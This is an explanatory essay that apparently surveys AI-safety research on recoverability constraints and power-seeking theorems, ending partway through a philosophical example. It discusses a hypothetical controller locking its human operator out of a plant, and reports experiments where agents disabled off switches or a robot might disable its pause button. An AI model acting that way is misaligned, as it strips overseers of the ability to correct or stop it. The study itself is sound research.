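# Recoverability as a hard constraint and as an objective: does the constraint avoid the pressure to seek power?

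## Recoverability as an objective and as a constraint

A system is recoverable if it can still return to a chosen set of acceptable states from its current one. For example, an engineer who copies a database before changing it keeps it recoverable. Recoverability attracts attention in AI safety because many of the outcomes people fear from advanced AI are permanent, and a system that always stays recoverable leaves people time to notice and repair mistakes.

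Designers can give an AI agent a recoverability objective to maximise, such as the probability that a return would succeed. They can instead impose recoverability as a hard constraint, a condition that a plan must meet before it may run. The agent gets no credit for exceeding the constraint, and a separate checker confirms that it holds. The choice matters because a group of theorems about reward-maximising agents implies that most goals favour keeping options open and gaining control. Maximising recoverability seems to encourage the same behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether a constraint does too.

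### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

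A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the value of a policy as the discounted reward it collects on average from the starting state, and an optimal policy as one whose value no other policy exceeds. The dispute about constraints starts from the fact that a policy can meet a threshold on some quantity without being optimal for that quantity.

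### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known framework for running an AI system under a checked constraint is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for designs with three components around the AI. A world model describes mathematically how actions change the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI's policy meets the specification under the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

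In the formal version, the specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if that number falls in a "permissible set". For recoverability, the natural choice of number is the probability of a successful return, and the natural permissible set is all values from some threshold δ up to 1.

The cap at 1 is deliberate, because a specification in this framework may not include an unbounded score. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that an agent should be able to satisfy a specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once the condition holds, more effort does not raise the score. Any policy that passes the check is acceptable, regardless of how developers produced the AI.

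Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model errs with probability at most ε in each step, a property that the verifier has proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, a bound that falls as n grows. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and having the verifier check the specification against every behaviour in the set.

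This is still largely a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, including guarantees that hold only with a stated probability. It describes sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a goal for the next generation of agents, which is to learn world models from experience that a verifier can analyse formally. It describes some of the parts as already available.

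### Three definitions of recoverability

Every definition starts from a set of home states, the acceptable states that must stay reachable. Someone has to choose them, and the original state can be a poor choice. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways of undoing AI agents' actions on files and databases, including cases where someone else had made changes after the agent. Restoring the saved copy of a file reproduced the starting point exactly, but it also erased the other person's work.

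The weakest definition requires only that the system can reach a home state from every state it can get into. In temporal logic, a formal language for describing how systems behave over time, this condition is AG EF home. AG means "at every point on all paths", and EF means "eventually, on at least one path".

Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, call this a recovery property and illustrate it with a controller for aircraft landing gear. Suppose the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is up, and the controller restarts with the lever still on "retract". The controller then enters a state that loops on itself, and the crew can no longer lower the gear. Normal operation never triggers the bug, but a check of AG EF exposes it. Switching the controller off and on again would fix the fault, but the model doesn't include that action, and the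 check covers only recovery that is possible within the model.

A log of past behaviour cannot establish recoverability. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) compares two systems that can cycle through the same three states forever. One can always leave the cycle and reach its target, while the other has no exit. Both can produce exactly the same run, so a verifier needs a world model of the possible moves to tell them apart. A similar difficulty arises for reward functions. Skalse and Abate classify the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" as a modal task, one that judges an agent partly on what it could have done, and they prove that ordinary reward functions typically cannot express such tasks.

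*On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* (2021) defines recoverability as a property similar to AG EF. A system is recoverable if it can never reach a point of no return, which is a state that still meets every requirement but from which a breach is inevitable.

Physical systems rarely pass a test this strict. A robot helicopter learning to fly always has some small chance of a crash from which it cannot recover by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replace certainty with a probability. The agent leaves its home state and follows a policy π until somebody recalls it at a random moment, when a return policy takes over. The policy π is δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ. For the helicopter, this means that whenever the experimenters decide to stop,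 it can land safely with at least that probability.

The condition applies to whole policies and cannot be reduced to a list of forbidden states. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small MDP in which the same action in the same state belongs to one policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and to another that is certain to reach a dead end. The definition also requires a single return policy that does well enough across all the maps the agent considers possible, so it is not enough for each map to contain a way back. If an agent gives equal odds to two maps that put the route home in different places, it knows that a route exists but not which one to take. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it excludes some safe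 policies.

Neither definition specifies who brings about the return. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, show how much this can matter, using the example of processors that share a memory. The older logic could express that a given processor will always be able to reach the memory if all the processors cooperate, which they call "collaborative possibility". Their own logic can express that the processor can reach the memory no matter what the others do, which they call "adversarial possibility". AG EF expresses collaborative possibility, so it holds even if the only way back requires an action that only the AI agent can take and never will.

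The strongest definition replaces the processor with a person and requires that, from every reachable state, a named human can force a return to a home state whatever the agent does. In the notation of Alur and colleagues, this is AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F home, where the double brackets mean that the player inside them has a strategy that guarantees what follows, whatever the other players do. Their logic has no probabilities, but one can add a threshold here too by requiring that the human can force the return with probability at least δ.

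It is easy to reverse this requirement by mistake, so that the agent, rather than a human, must be able to restore the old state. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly restorable only if the acting party can restore the old state without another person's help. That is a sensible rule for deciding which tool calls an agent may make unsupervised. But an agent that holds the only key to the backups could satisfy it, and no human could then force a restoration.

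(Engineers also use the word for something else. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, mean by it a system's ability, after a failure, to pick a saved state and a next step that the evidence supports, or else to withhold automatic continuation. That concerns where to resume interrupted work, and a system could do it well while destroying things that no saved state covers.)

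### The objective beside the constraint

Write ρ(π) for the probability that a return succeeds when the agent follows policy π. The two uses of recoverability then look like this:

| Use | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Objective | Choose the policy π with the highest ρ(π) |
| Constraint | Permit a policy π only if ρ(π) ≥ δ |

Suppose the available policies have return probabilities of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.999. Under the objective, the third is best, though a policy at 0.9991 would be better still. A constraint with δ = 0.95 permits all three without ranking them. With δ = 0.999, only the third remains, so a constraint set at the highest attainable level selects the same policies as the objective.

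Any of the three definitions can serve as an objective or as a constraint. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which studies agents that stay open to human correction, includes something close to the human-forced definition in the objective. It defines an auxiliary reward of 1 when the off-switch works and 0 when it does not.

A recoverability constraint rules out some policies but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to follow, whereas an objective picks out a best policy, or a few tied for best. For example, *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes a method that produces a "multi-strategy", which is a set of allowed actions for each state, as large as possible, such that any way of choosing among them satisfies the required property. The controller must still choose one of the allowed actions at each step.

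The selection rule determines which permitted policy the agent follows. The rule may be to choose the one that earns the most task reward, to pick one at random, or to keep a fixed default as long as it passes the check. Moldovan and Abbeel use a reward for exploration, so their agent chooses the permitted policy that earns the most exploration reward. Guaranteed safe AI does not specify a selection rule, since its definition requires only that the chosen policy pass the check.

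If the agent selects its policy by task reward, the recoverability constraint changes what the agent does only when it excludes the policy the agent would otherwise choose. The constraint is binding in that case and slack otherwise.

It is unclear whether theorems about reward maximisers also cover an agent that maximises a task reward under a constraint. They would if the reward and the constraint could be combined into a single reward function. Skalse and Abate study the instruction to maximise one reward provided that another reaches a threshold. They prove that no single reward function ranks all policies in the same order as this instruction, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. However, any policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward function, so a constrained agent that follows such a policy is still maximising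 some reward.

### A plant, a controller and an operator

Suppose an AI controller and a human operator run a plant together. At the start of each period, the controller either leaves the operator's access open or locks the operator out. In each period, the chance of a mistake that makes the plant impossible to restore is 1% if the operator has access and 0.1% if the operator is locked out.

| State of the plant | Controller's action | Chance that the plant can still be restored next period |
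|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Leave access open | 99% |
| Restorable | Lock the operator out | 99.9% |
| Impossible to restore | Either | 0% |

The home states are the states where the plant is in working order. The operator is honest but fallible, and the controller can reopen access at the start of any later period. A policy that leaves access open for k periods out of n therefore keeps the plant restorable throughout with probability 0.99ᵏ × 0.999ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The percentages are illustrative and were chosen to make the human the greater hazard, because that is when recoverability and human control conflict.

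Some risk remains whatever the controller does, so no policy here satisfies AG EF. A usable constraint must instead require that the plant stay restorable over n periods with probability at least δ. The example leaves open how high to set δ, how many periods to count, which selection rule to use, and whether the operator in particular must be able to force the return.

A controller that maximises the probability of return has a clear reason to lock the operator out. Suppose instead that it only has to keep that probability at or above δ, and that a verifier checks this. Do the theorems about reward-maximising agents still give reason to expect the controller to take control from the operator?

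## What the theorem about optimal policies proves

The expectation that the controller will take control rests largely on one theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in environments with a certain symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Researchers had already argued informally that agents with very different goals would all seek power, and sceptics had replied that they were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues assume no such instincts. They fix an environment, vary the reward function, and count how many reward functions make each action optimal.

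### An environment with eight states

Their running example is a small graph. The agent starts at a junction and has three moves, none of which it can take back:

- **Shut down.** The agent enters a state called Off and stays there for good.
- **Go left.** From an entrance, the agent moves on to L1 or L2. It can stay in L1 as long as it likes, or visit L2, but from L2 it must go straight back to L1.
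- **Go right.** From an entrance, the agent moves on to R1 or R2. It can stay in either one or move between them.

(These names replace the paper's symbols.) Every move has a certain outcome here, though the theorem also covers environments with chance in them.

### Visit distributions

A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent follows policy π from state s, and the discount factor is γ, the entry for a state s′ is

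f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s′ at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 1/2, an agent that stays in Off makes 2 discounted visits to Off and none to any other state. An agent that alternates between L1 and L2, starting in L1, makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2.

The value of a policy is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of that state. The environment fixes which visit distributions the agent can choose from, and the reward function only determines which of them is best. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. At the junction, the agent has eleven options: one through Off, four through the left room and six through the right.

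Some of these are never the single best choice. Whatever the rewards are, the better of staying in R1 and staying in R2 is at least as good as moving back and forth between them. But alternating between L1 and L2 can be the single best choice, because the agent has no way to stay in L2.

### The formula for POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

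POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the best value attainable from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a per-step value, because the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in Off collects the same reward at every future step, and that reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. An agent in R1 can spend every future step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3. The POWER of L1 is between 1/2 and 2/3, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

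| State | POWER | POWER when γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.611 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

An agent with n lasting options, all one step away, would have a POWER of n/(n + 1). Each additional option increases POWER, but by less than the one before.

An action "seeks more POWER" than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition doesn't guarantee that the action is more likely to be optimal, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. In another small graph, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second action to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. The state with more POWER is a detour for most goals but helps a few greatly, and those few raise the average. Proving that optimal policies tend to seek POWER therefore requires conditions on the environment.

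The measure also covers only what the agent itself can achieve, not what anyone else can. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents. For the plant, people care most about this effect on others.

### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform draws. If the agent's reward function is certain to give 1 in Off and 0 in every other state, no state has more POWER than Off. A general claim therefore can't depend on choosing a favourable distribution.

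To reach this result, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list all the variants that result from swapping which states receive which rewards. They call this list the reward function's orbit. Thorstad (2026) doubts that counts of these variants predict behaviour, but gives an example on the same graph in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Off has a reward of 3, the two inner states of the left room have 2 each, the two inner states of the right room have 1 each, and every other state has 0. An agent with these rewards shuts down. If Off swaps rewards with a state in either room, the agent goes to that room instead.

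"Most" is then a comparison of two counts within an orbit. Going right is optimal for most reward functions, compared with going left, if in every orbit the variants that favour right are at least as numerous as the variants that favour left. The simplest orbits have one special state and seven ordinary ones, which makes eight variants:

| Reward function | Only right is optimal | Only left is optimal | No difference |
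|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one state, 0 elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 in one state, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The first two columns compare right with left and ignore shutting down. With a single prize, the two rooms tie, because each has three states that could hold it. With a single penalty, right does better, because an agent in the right room can avoid a penalty on R1 by staying in R2, but an agent in the left room cannot avoid a penalty on L1.

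So "most" is weaker than it sounds. The comparison leaves out variants of the reward function that don't separate the two actions, and these are the majority in the penalty orbit. Among the remaining variants, a bare majority or even a tie is enough. But the claim holds for every orbit, whatever reward function one starts from. It also holds when one is unsure of the reward function and has only a probability distribution over the possibilities, since one can shuffle the distribution in the same way.

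### Why the larger set wins the count

The proof depends on swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. This turns each of the agent's options at L1, staying or alternating, into an option at R1. The reverse isn't true, because from R1 the agent can also move to R2 and stay there. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the options at R1 contain a copy of the options at L1.

Now take a reward function R under which L1 is worth more than R1, and let R′ be the same function after the swap. Two facts follow from the copy:

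- Whatever made L1 valuable under R has a counterpart at R1 under R′. So R1 is worth at least as much under R′ as L1 was under R.
- Whatever the agent can do from L1 under R′ has a counterpart at R1 under R. So L1 is worth at most as much under R′ as R1 was under R.

Written as a chain, with V for the best attainable value:

V(L1 under R′) ≤ V(R1 under R) < V(L1 under R) ≤ V(R1 under R′)

The swap reverses the preference. Performing it twice restores the original reward function, so no two reward functions share a partner. Each variant that favours L1 therefore has its own partner that favours R1, which means at least as many variants favour R1 as favour L1. The same argument works for POWER, with averages in place of single values.

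To move from comparing states to comparing actions, Turner and colleagues require that the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking those actions. Otherwise the swap could also change the value of some third course of action and invalidate the comparison. The junction meets this condition because the rooms have no other doors and the swap doesn't affect Off. Going right therefore tends to be optimal compared with going left. The comparison with shutting down needs a looser version of the argument because neither room contains an exact copy of staying in Off. The agent is in Off from its first step, but it must pass through an entrance before it reaches a room's lasting states.

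The tendency can be benign. Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. Reasons to avoid shutdown and to avoid irreversible damage can both come from the same kind of counting argument, which is part of why recoverability and power-seeking are so hard to separate.

### Average reward and terminal states

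Under discounting, an exact copy requires every course of action on the smaller side to have a counterpart on the larger side with the same timing and probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments satisfy this, and their main theorem relaxes the requirement for agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on how often it visits each state in the long run, not on the route it takes to get there.

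From the junction there are six long-run patterns: staying in Off, L1, R1 or R2, alternating in the left room, and alternating in the right room. Alternating in the right room is never the unique best, which leaves five. The theorem compares two sets of patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best, then for most reward functions an optimal agent ends up following a pattern from the larger set rather than the smaller.

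The theorem drew attention for its application to shutdown. An agent that enters Off stays in that one pattern and can never reach another. If the agent could stay somewhere else instead, at least as many variants of any reward function favour ending up elsewhere as favour Off. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. A player who moves into a ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of rewarding states, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

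The theorem guarantees only that at least as many variants favour the larger set as the smaller one, but the margin can be much bigger. Suppose the agent can end up staying in any of N states, including off, no other long-run pattern is available, and the states all have different rewards. Off then has the highest reward in exactly one out of every N variants. If N is 1,000, 99.9% of the variants favour avoiding shutdown. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves lower bounds on the size of the tendency and extends the theorems to many agents that are not optimal.

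These results describe where an agent ends up, but not what it passes through on the way. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to idle forever on one particular spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in environments with the right structure, but they only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe the full state of the world, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

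The theorem has four assumptions that matter for an agent under a recoverability constraint: the goal is a reward over states, the policy is optimal, the environment has the right symmetry, and every variant of the reward function counts equally.

### Is the goal a reward over states?

The strict form of the constraint, where a return must always remain possible, can be written as a reward function if the environment is known. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies exactly as a modal task does, although no single reward function does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. To write the instruction to stay able to return as a reward function, a designer would have to list every state with no way back and penalise the agent for entering it. Skalse and Abate consider this too laborious to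 be a real solution. But Turner and colleagues' theorem covers such a reward function, because they also hold the environment fixed.

But we learn little about the agent from it. Under a reward of −1 for dead ends and 0 elsewhere, every policy that avoids the dead ends is optimal. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it. If Off is the only dead end, going left and going right both count as optimal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to choose one over the other.

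A probabilistic threshold fits worse. Suppose δ = 0.95, policy A returns with probability 0.99 and policy B with probability 0.90. An agent that follows A nine times in ten and B otherwise returns with probability 0.981, so this mixture passes. A reward function that made exactly the passing policies optimal would have to give A and the mixture the same value. But the mixture's value is a weighted average of the values of A and B, so B would have that value too and would also be optimal, although it fails the check. The same argument shows that no reward function can replace the constraint whenever one policy exceeds the threshold and another falls below it.

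### Is the policy optimal?

Whether a constrained agent meets the theorem's optimality assumption depends on how it chooses among the permitted policies. One rule is to take the permitted policy with the most task reward. If the constraint is slack, that policy is also optimal among all policies, so the agent meets the assumption in full. If the constraint is binding, the policy is optimal only among those permitted. The theorem compares all policies, so applying it to this smaller set requires checking that its other conditions still hold there. An agent that picks a permitted policy at random, or keeps a default policy as long as the constraint permits it, need not be optimal for any objective its designers specified.

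We can use the theorem to predict an agent's behaviour only when the reward function comes first and the policy follows from it. Every policy with a fixed action in each state is optimal for some reward function, including the policy that shuts down at once and the policy that never does. A reward function constructed afterwards to fit the agent's behaviour therefore adds no information beyond the behaviour itself.

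### Does the environment have the right symmetry?

Symmetry belongs to the environment, so an agent cannot escape it by having a different kind of goal. A constraint can still change which options remain available to compare. On the eight-state graph, the effect depends heavily on the choice of home states. If the agent must always be able to reach one of them, the permitted first moves are as follows:

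| Home states | Permitted first moves |
|---|---|
| Off | Shut down |
| L1 | Go left |
| L1 and R1 | Go left or right |
| L1, R1 and Off | All three |

If L1 is the only home state, the constraint excludes the right room, so that room's extra options no longer matter. If L1 and R1 are both home states, it excludes neither room. An agent that picks the permitted policy with the most task reward then chooses between left and right as before, and most task rewards still favour the right. The constraint also forbids shutting down, because nothing leads back out of Off. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown has to include Off among the home states or model a way to switch the agent on again.

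As it stands, the plant lacks the symmetry the theorem requires. The controller's two actions carry different risks of making the plant impossible to restore, and no relabelling of states turns one risk into the other, so neither action's options contain a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues name this kind of irregular randomness as an obstacle to applying their theorem. The average-reward version of the theorem doesn't help either, because over an unlimited future the plant is certain to become unrestorable under both actions.

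Counting reward functions directly gives a tie between locking the operator out and leaving access open. Any reward function that assigns more reward to the restorable state favours locking the operator out, and its swapped variant favours leaving access open. The controller's reason to lock the operator out came from one particular objective, the probability of return, not from what most reward functions favour. The theorem could apply in a more detailed model if locking the operator out left the controller everything it could do before and added some courses of action that the operator would have blocked, because the larger set would then contain a copy of the smaller.

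### Does every variant of the reward count equally?

Turner and colleagues give each member of an orbit the same weight, though they note that some members may be more likely in practice. Designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random, but Turner and colleagues reply that reward functions that avoid bad power-seeking may still be hard to specify.

An agent with only a constraint has no reward function to shuffle. One could shuffle the home states instead, but someone chose those acceptable states for a reason, and most rearrangements would include states that nobody wants to return to. If the agent also has a task reward, one can hold the constraint fixed and count over shuffles of the task reward. This gives a well-defined version of the question, provided the selection rule is to maximise the task reward.

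For an agent that selects at random, we would have to count policies, and the result depends on how the agent makes its random choice. Suppose the agent at the junction may take any action. If it picks one of its eleven visit distributions with equal probability, it goes right with probability 6/11 and shuts down with probability 1/11. If it picks its first move with equal probability, both probabilities are 1/3.

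## The view that a constraint removes the pressure

A controller that maximises the probability of return will keep raising it whenever it can. People who prefer a constraint argue that this open-endedness creates the pressure to seek power, and that a constraint avoids it by requiring nothing more once it is met.

### Why every gain counts

These are the chances that the plant stays restorable throughout, for a controller that leaves access open in every period and for one that locks the operator out in every period:

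| Periods | Always open | Always locked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 |

Replacing an open period with a locked one multiplies the chance of success by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, no matter how many periods the controller has already locked. So at any horizon, the best policy is to lock the operator out at the start and never reopen access.

A maximiser would act on a gap of any size. If the operator's risk fell from 1% to 0.101% per period, the controller would still lock the operator out, for a gain of one chance in 100,000, because the objective gives no weight to the operator's authority over the plant. If the operator were safer than the controller, with a risk of 0.05%, the same controller would leave access open permanently. The objective gives the controller a reason to remove any hazard it can, and those hazards often include people.

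### Penalties for lost reachability

Small simulations have produced this kind of interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wanted a general way to stop an agent from breaking things on the way to its goal, without having to list everything breakable. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), they subtract a penalty from the agent's task reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

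The baseline is a state used for comparison, such as the agent's starting state. The function d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

One choice for d is unreachability, which is 1 minus the agent's best chance of getting back to the baseline state. (A discounted version also charges for slow returns.) This is close to the return probability in the plant example. Its drawback is that any irreversible step incurs the full penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

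d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, from 0 if it can never get there to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, with no credit for gains. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a related penalty called attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could score on a set of reward functions instead of which states it could reach.

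One of their test environments is a sushi restaurant on a grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties knocked the dish off the belt. Eating sushi is irreversible, and these penalties count lost options against the agent even when someone else caused the loss.

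Both routes to the goal earn the same task reward, so even a tiny penalty can determine which route the agent takes. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best-performing one for each penalty, but the two penalties still produced interference.

The unreachability penalty did not, though it resembles the plant's objective most closely. This was only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum. In the plant, the controller can still improve the odds of a return by locking the operator out.

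Krakovna and colleagues stopped the interference by changing the baseline to the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. This baseline caused a new problem in an environment where the agent earns points for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so several versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and including the delayed effects of both, removed this incentive.

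In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, agents disabled the switch if their relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but left it alone if the penalty counted any change. This is probably because an agent can reach more if it stays on than if it is switched off, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't count that gain.

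Krakovna and colleagues present these experiments, which used simple learning agents on tiny grids, as a proof of concept. Still, the results suggest that the pressure depends on what the objective counts. If "doing nothing" in the plant means leaving access open, then a penalty for losses relative to that baseline is zero whether the controller leaves access open or locks the operator out. The controller no longer has a reason to prefer locking the operator out, even though it is still maximising something.

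### Objectives that measure human power

Another proposal keeps the objective but changes whose abilities it measures. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain it, given how people behave and what the robot itself does. The person's power, in bits, is then

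W = log₂ Σ V(g)², summed over the possible goals

Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. When the robot combines the power of several people, it gives the most weight to those with the least. Taking away one person's last two-way choice lowers the combined power by more than the robot could raise it by giving extra options to any one other person who already had such a choice.

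Heitzig and Potham trained a robot that doesn't need to know what anyone wants. They trained it five times in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Under this objective, a lockout at the plant would be a loss, since the operator could no longer achieve anything there. The operator's losses if the plant became impossible to restore would also count, and the robot would trade one against the other. Heitzig and Potham describe some uncomfortable trades of this kind. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will generally disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because a destroyed robot can never help the person again. If the robot considers itself very useful to people, it may disable the pause button too. It may also end up with more power than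 the person without aiming to, for instance if its research produces findings that only the robot can understand.

A newer version of the proposal derives the measure from explicit axioms. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that relative reachability and attainable utility measure what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's perspective, not what humans can do. Their robot still maximises, but "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. This makes extreme behaviour less likely, but the robot still favours whatever raises the measure.

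It also matters whose power the measure includes. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment, meaning how strongly the user's actions influence which states come next. The assistants worked on grids that the user shared with a bystander, and could move boxes that blocked people's paths. In 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant that had not learned to favour the user. The assistants' objective left out the bystander, much as the plant's objective leaves out the operator's authority, but it did not reward getting in the bystander's way.

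### Why a constraint leaves the controller indifferent

Now suppose that the controller only has to keep the plant restorable over ten periods with probability at least 0.90. Leaving access open throughout gives 0.904, and locking the operator out throughout gives 0.990, so both pass. The controller can open or close access in each period, and all 1,024 possible schedules pass because none does worse than leaving access open throughout. The difference of 8.6 percentage points, which decided the maximiser's choice, doesn't matter to this controller. If it has no other aim, it has no reason to prefer locking the operator out or leaving access open, so the constraint removes the pressure without protecting the operator. This indifference lasts only while open access passes. Over eleven periods, open access would give 0.895, which is below the threshold.

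A developer can easily lose this indifference by turning the constraint into a reward. Suppose the controller earns 1 if the plant is still restorable at the end and 0 if it isn't. A policy's average reward is then its probability of success. Policies that are certain to succeed would all tie as optimal, as they do under a penalty for dead ends, but every policy in the plant carries some risk. The controller therefore locks the operator out again, because doing so gives a success probability of 0.990 rather than 0.904.

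To preserve the tie, the developer must give the score of 1 to every policy that passes the check, even if the outcome is bad. This scores whole policies, and no reward over states can reproduce it, as the example of mixing a passing policy with a failing one showed. The argument from indifference therefore depends on the verifier checking the policy before it runs. It doesn't apply to an agent trained with a bonus for successful returns.

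*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends constraints on AI systems on philosophical grounds. An absolutist agent compares its options first by how well they respect its duties, and only then by how much value they produce. Since almost any act carries some risk of violating a duty, the agent rounds the expected severity of the violation, so that small enough risks count as zero. This rounding plays roughly the same role as δ in the plant.

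Barrington applies this to shutdown. Earlier proposals tried to make an agent exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses its off button, which is very hard to do. An absolutist agent can prefer that nobody presses the button, because it has duties not to interfere with the button and to comply if somebody presses it. Barrington concedes that the agent would still have a motive to look for loopholes in these duties, so designers must specify them precisely and train the agent properly to follow them.

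The tie-breaking step reveals a weakness in the argument from indifference. Barrington notes that violating a duty usually also makes the outcome worse, so when two risks round to the same number, the agent still prefers the smaller one. If such an agent runs the plant, has been told that losing it is both forbidden and bad, and treats open access and a lockout as equally permissible, it will choose the lockout because 0.990 is better than 0.904. The constraint removes the pressure only if the rule for choosing among permissible options doesn't use the same quantity. A separate duty not to interfere with the operator, like the one Barrington proposes for the off button, would stop the lockout, but the protection would then come from that duty rather than from the recoverability constraint.

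Barrington uses an example to argue that an agent with a risk threshold is not just an ordinary maximiser with an unusual goal. Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, is pointing a revolver at Amber. The revolver has 100 chambers and one bullet. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens Amber.

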